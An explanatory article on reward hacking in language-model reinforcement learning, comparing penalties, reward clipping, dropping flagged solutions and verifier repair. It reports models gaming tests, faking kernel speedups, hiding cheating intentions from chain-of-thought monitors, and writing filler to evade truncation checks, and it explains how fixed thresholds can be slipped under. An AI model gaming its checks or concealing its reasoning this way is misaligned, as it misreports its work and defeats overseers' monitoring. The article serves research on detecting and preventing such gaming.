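Unusually short, fast or low-compute solutions may stop being a useful sign of gaming once training penalizes them. The penalty teaches a model to avoid whatever the detector flags, either by solving the task or by gaming the verifier less conspicuously. Researchers have seen models learn to fool several kinds of detector during training, but nobody seems to have reported a model that slowed down a fake solution to make its runtime look normal. Repairing the verifier is usually safer than penalizing what the detector flags, because the trick then gets no reward, though repairs rarely close every loophole.

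Developers can respond to a flagged solution in four ways:

| Response | What happens to the solution | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Penalize it | It loses points | To avoid what the detector flags |
| Clip its reward | It earns points up to a limit | That gaming pays, but no more than a good honest solution |
| Drop it | It has no effect on training | Nothing from this solution, while unflagged gaming still pays |
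| Repair the verifier | It fails or gets its true score | That this trick no longer pays |

### Why a penalty can favor inconspicuous gaming

When METR described o3's cheating in June 2025, it warned against simply giving a negative reward whenever a monitor catches a model doing so. The penalty would discourage some gaming, but training would still reward any gaming that the monitor missed.

Suppose training penalizes every speedup above 10×. A kernel that fakes a 1,200× speedup loses its reward, while one that fakes 8× keeps it. Training then makes 8× fakes more common, so the threshold catches a smaller share of the gaming.

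Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, observed such a shift with other detectors. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems that it could pass by overwriting the function that runs the tests. An LLM judge or a probe (a small classifier of the model's internal activity) penalized the gaming it detected, but most runs still ended in gaming. In three runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%, so switching judges afterward would not have restored the signal.

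Evading the judge increased the model's expected reward. A gamed solution earned 3.5 points, minus 3 if the judge flagged it. If the judge caught 90% of the gaming, a gamed solution would earn 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average, against about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Gaming would earn more than an honest attempt if the model found a version that the judge caught less than 75% of the time.

Wong and colleagues also simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate but made their mistakes at random. These worked as well as the real detectors or better, even where the real ones had been more accurate before training, because random mistakes leave no pattern for the model to exploit. A fixed threshold on length or resource use, by contrast, misses all gaming on one side of it, and a model should easily learn to stay on that side.

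Harsher penalties suppressed more gaming, but at the harshest setting, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that a large fixed penalty also hurts honest solutions, and that a discount concentrated on high-scoring gamed solutions works better.

### Training against the chain of thought

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalized a model for signs of cheating in its chain of thought. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that the penalty can remove the visible signs faster than the cheating itself. According to *Countdown-Code*, the model still cheated at high rates while hiding its intentions.

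Later studies also found that models hide their reasoning, but not always in response to a penalty. Zhou and Tao cite work in which training that judged only the model's outputs also made its reasoning less revealing, and the effect spread to new tasks. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that models often disguised their gaming in their reasoning when the prompt prohibited it, although nothing in the training rewarded concealment.

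Penalties can work when the detector is hard to fool. In *Countdown-Code*, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it can also edit the tests or the problem. All gaming here involves a forbidden change to a file, so comparing the files catches it. Penalties brought gaming below 20% while honest performance kept improving. A threshold on length, time or compute can't offer the same protection, because much gaming falls within the normal range on those measures.

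### Has anyone observed padding?

Zhou and Tao came closest to testing for padded reasoning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on short Python tasks with one visible test each, which the model gamed mainly by hardcoding the test's answer. They penalized the model if it already gave its final answer when its reasoning was cut off early. This penalty resembles TRACE, the method from the section on reasoning tokens, which padding alone shouldn't fool.

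In three of six runs, the model learned to write generic planning text before hardcoding the answer. When cut off during this text, it no longer gave the hardcoded answer, so it avoided the penalty. By the end, 88% to 94% of its solutions in these runs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, compared with 9% to 16% in the other three. The median penalty score was zero in all six runs, so the score could not distinguish the runs with heavy gaming from the others.

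The model put filler before the answer without writing more overall. Its reasoning averaged 423 to 548 characters in the three runs with heavy gaming, compared with 576 in a run without a penalty, so a token count would not have revealed the change.

| Cost measure | Evidence of padding to avoid detection |
|---|---|
| Runtime | Predicted, apparently not observed |
| Code length | Added explanations and printed test results, but to persuade a judge |
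| Token count | Filler before the answer, but no increase in the total |
| Tool calls | Predicted, apparently not observed |

The code-length evidence comes from Wong and colleagues. Under the judge's penalty, the share of gamed solutions with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labeled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These additions made the responses look more legitimate, and any extra length was a side effect of that.

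*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* describes useless kernels that add zeros or copy a finished result. These are also a kind of padding, but the paper doesn't present them as a response to a penalty.

None of these experiments penalized solutions for using too little code, time or compute, so the absence of padding is weak evidence that models wouldn't pad under such a penalty. Padding a runtime would be easy, since a program only has to wait. Waiting wouldn't lower the score unless the score depended on speed, in which case the best fake would wait just long enough to keep its speed below the threshold for a penalty.

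### Dropping flagged solutions

If 10 of 100 solutions are gamed and a detector flags six, dropping those six leaves four gamed solutions that still earn full rewards. Wong and colleagues found that dropping flagged solutions kept the model from changing its internal activity to mislead the probe, but the model still learned kinds of gaming that the probe had never been able to recognize. With the LLM judge, dropping flagged solutions was no better than penalizing them.

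Dropping suspicious programs from training can be more useful when the check that flags them doesn't depend on length, speed or compute use. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) records which custom kernels actually run and excludes programs that look suspicious. This check can catch a program that falls back on the reference implementation, even if its runtime is ordinary.

Dropping gamed examples before reinforcement learning worked especially well in *Countdown-Code*, which first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. All had passed the tests, but about 1.2% were gamed. After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter model gamed 96% of its tasks. Removing the gamed examples first kept gaming near zero and gave the highest honest performance of any method tested. This filtering required an exact check of every example, which is easy for arithmetic but seldom available for real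 software.

### Clipping rewards in CUDA-L1

When training CUDA-L1, Li and colleagues standardize each reward by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, then clip the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. The training algorithm standardizes the clipped rewards again within each group of solutions to the same task.

Suppose the mean speedup is 1.5× and the standard deviation is 0.5. A 2× kernel is then one standard deviation above the mean and keeps its reward of 1. Every speedup above 2.25× gets the maximum reward of 1.5. The table shows the final scores for a group of three honest kernels and one fake. Training makes solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

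| Kernel | Final score without clipping | Final score with clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, 1× | −0.58 | −1.43 |
| Honest, 1.5× | −0.58 | −0.39 |
| Honest, 2× | −0.58 | 0.65 |
| Fake, 1,200× | 1.73 | 1.17 |

Without clipping, the fake kernel's speedup is so large that the honest kernels all get the same score, and training discourages the 2× kernel as much as the 1× one. Clipping restores the differences between the honest kernels. But the fake still scores highest, so clipping weakens the incentive to game the verifier without removing it.

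Clipping also lowers the score of a real breakthrough. If the fourth kernel had a genuine speedup of 10×, its score would fall from 1.72 to 1.17, the same score that a 2.25× kernel or the fake would get. Li and colleagues accept this and say they chose 1.5 because a 1.5× speedup is already significant. But the 1.5 in their formula is a number of standard deviations, so the speedup at which clipping starts depends on the other results.

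*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* limits the reward for speed with a smooth curve instead of a sudden cap. A correct kernel earns about 0.55 for matching the baseline, 0.77 for a 2× speedup and 0.96 for 4×. A faster kernel always earns more, but any speedup beyond 4×, real or fake, adds at most 0.04.

CUDA-L1 also uses a second model to check the code for gaming when the reward jumps sharply. Li and colleagues keep a store of past cases and add new kinds of gaming as they find them. The checking model receives the three cases most similar to the new code, which should help it catch variations on a known trick. But the check may miss gaming that raises the reward gradually, as may the rule for measuring large speedups again.

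### Repairing the verifier

METR suggests using a detector to find a loophole and then fixing the scoring function instead of punishing the model. Li and colleagues did this when they changed the timing code to include work on hidden streams. The new code measured the true runtime of kernels that used the trick and of legitimate kernels that used several streams. The model also got no reward for hiding the trick better.

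The main limit is that someone has to find each loophole. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated the search. They moved the verifier to a separate environment, then had one AI agent attack it and another patch it, over and over. They tested the result by asking stronger models to game 53 KernelBench tasks:

| Attacking model | Success without seeing the verifier, before → after | Success when able to read it, before → after |
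|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5% → 0% | 95.6% → 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.1% → 0% | 98.1% → 81.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9% → 1.9% | 64.2% → 44.0% |

Moving the verifier and its clock out of the attacker's reach accounted for nearly all the improvement against attackers that couldn't see the verifier. The team hasn't yet tested the method during reinforcement learning. A model in training usually can't read the verifier, but it gets thousands of scored attempts, so it might learn much of what it could have learned by reading it.

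Repairing a verifier can also make it reject honest work. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Opus 5 solved the task honestly in 91% of attempts after the full repair process. The figure was 71% when the team accepted patches without checking that honest solutions still passed.

A verifier is harder to repair when it is a learned model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained models for counseling and creative writing and scored their outputs with a model of human preferences. Retraining the scorer on discovered cases of gaming did not stop the gaming, but adding penalties and updating them during training let the models improve for longer.

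### How quickly rare gaming spreads

Gaming doesn't have to be common before training to become common later. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company asked a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded a particular word. It repeated the experiment with different words:

| Rewarded word | Responses with the word before training | Training steps until half had it |
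|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Its starting rate is about one response in 640, so with 128 responses per step it would at first appear about once every five steps. A reviewer who sampled a few responses then would almost certainly miss it.

A planted word is easier to learn than most gaming, because the model only has to write it to earn the reward. Rare gaming doesn't always spread in coding tasks. Six of the eight models that *Countdown-Code* trained without the contaminated examples never learned to game. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* also reports that gaming was harder than expected to produce through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit.

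The difficulty of the honest task explains some of the variation. When Wong and colleagues used easier problems and no detector, 60% of runs ended in gaming instead of 100%, and the gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Prime Intellect found moderate difficulty safest, because the model could still earn more reward by improving its honest work.

A stricter verifier can therefore backfire. When Prime Intellect secretly rewarded the word "silver", adding a rule against the letter "v" made the model use the word more, even though it contains a "v". The rule made the honest task so hard that using "silver" became the easier way to gain points.

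These results are a reason to read even a single suspicious outlier early in training. In Prime Intellect's runs, the rewarded word went from almost no responses to half of them in about 20 steps. Once a trick is that common, a very short runtime is no longer an outlier.
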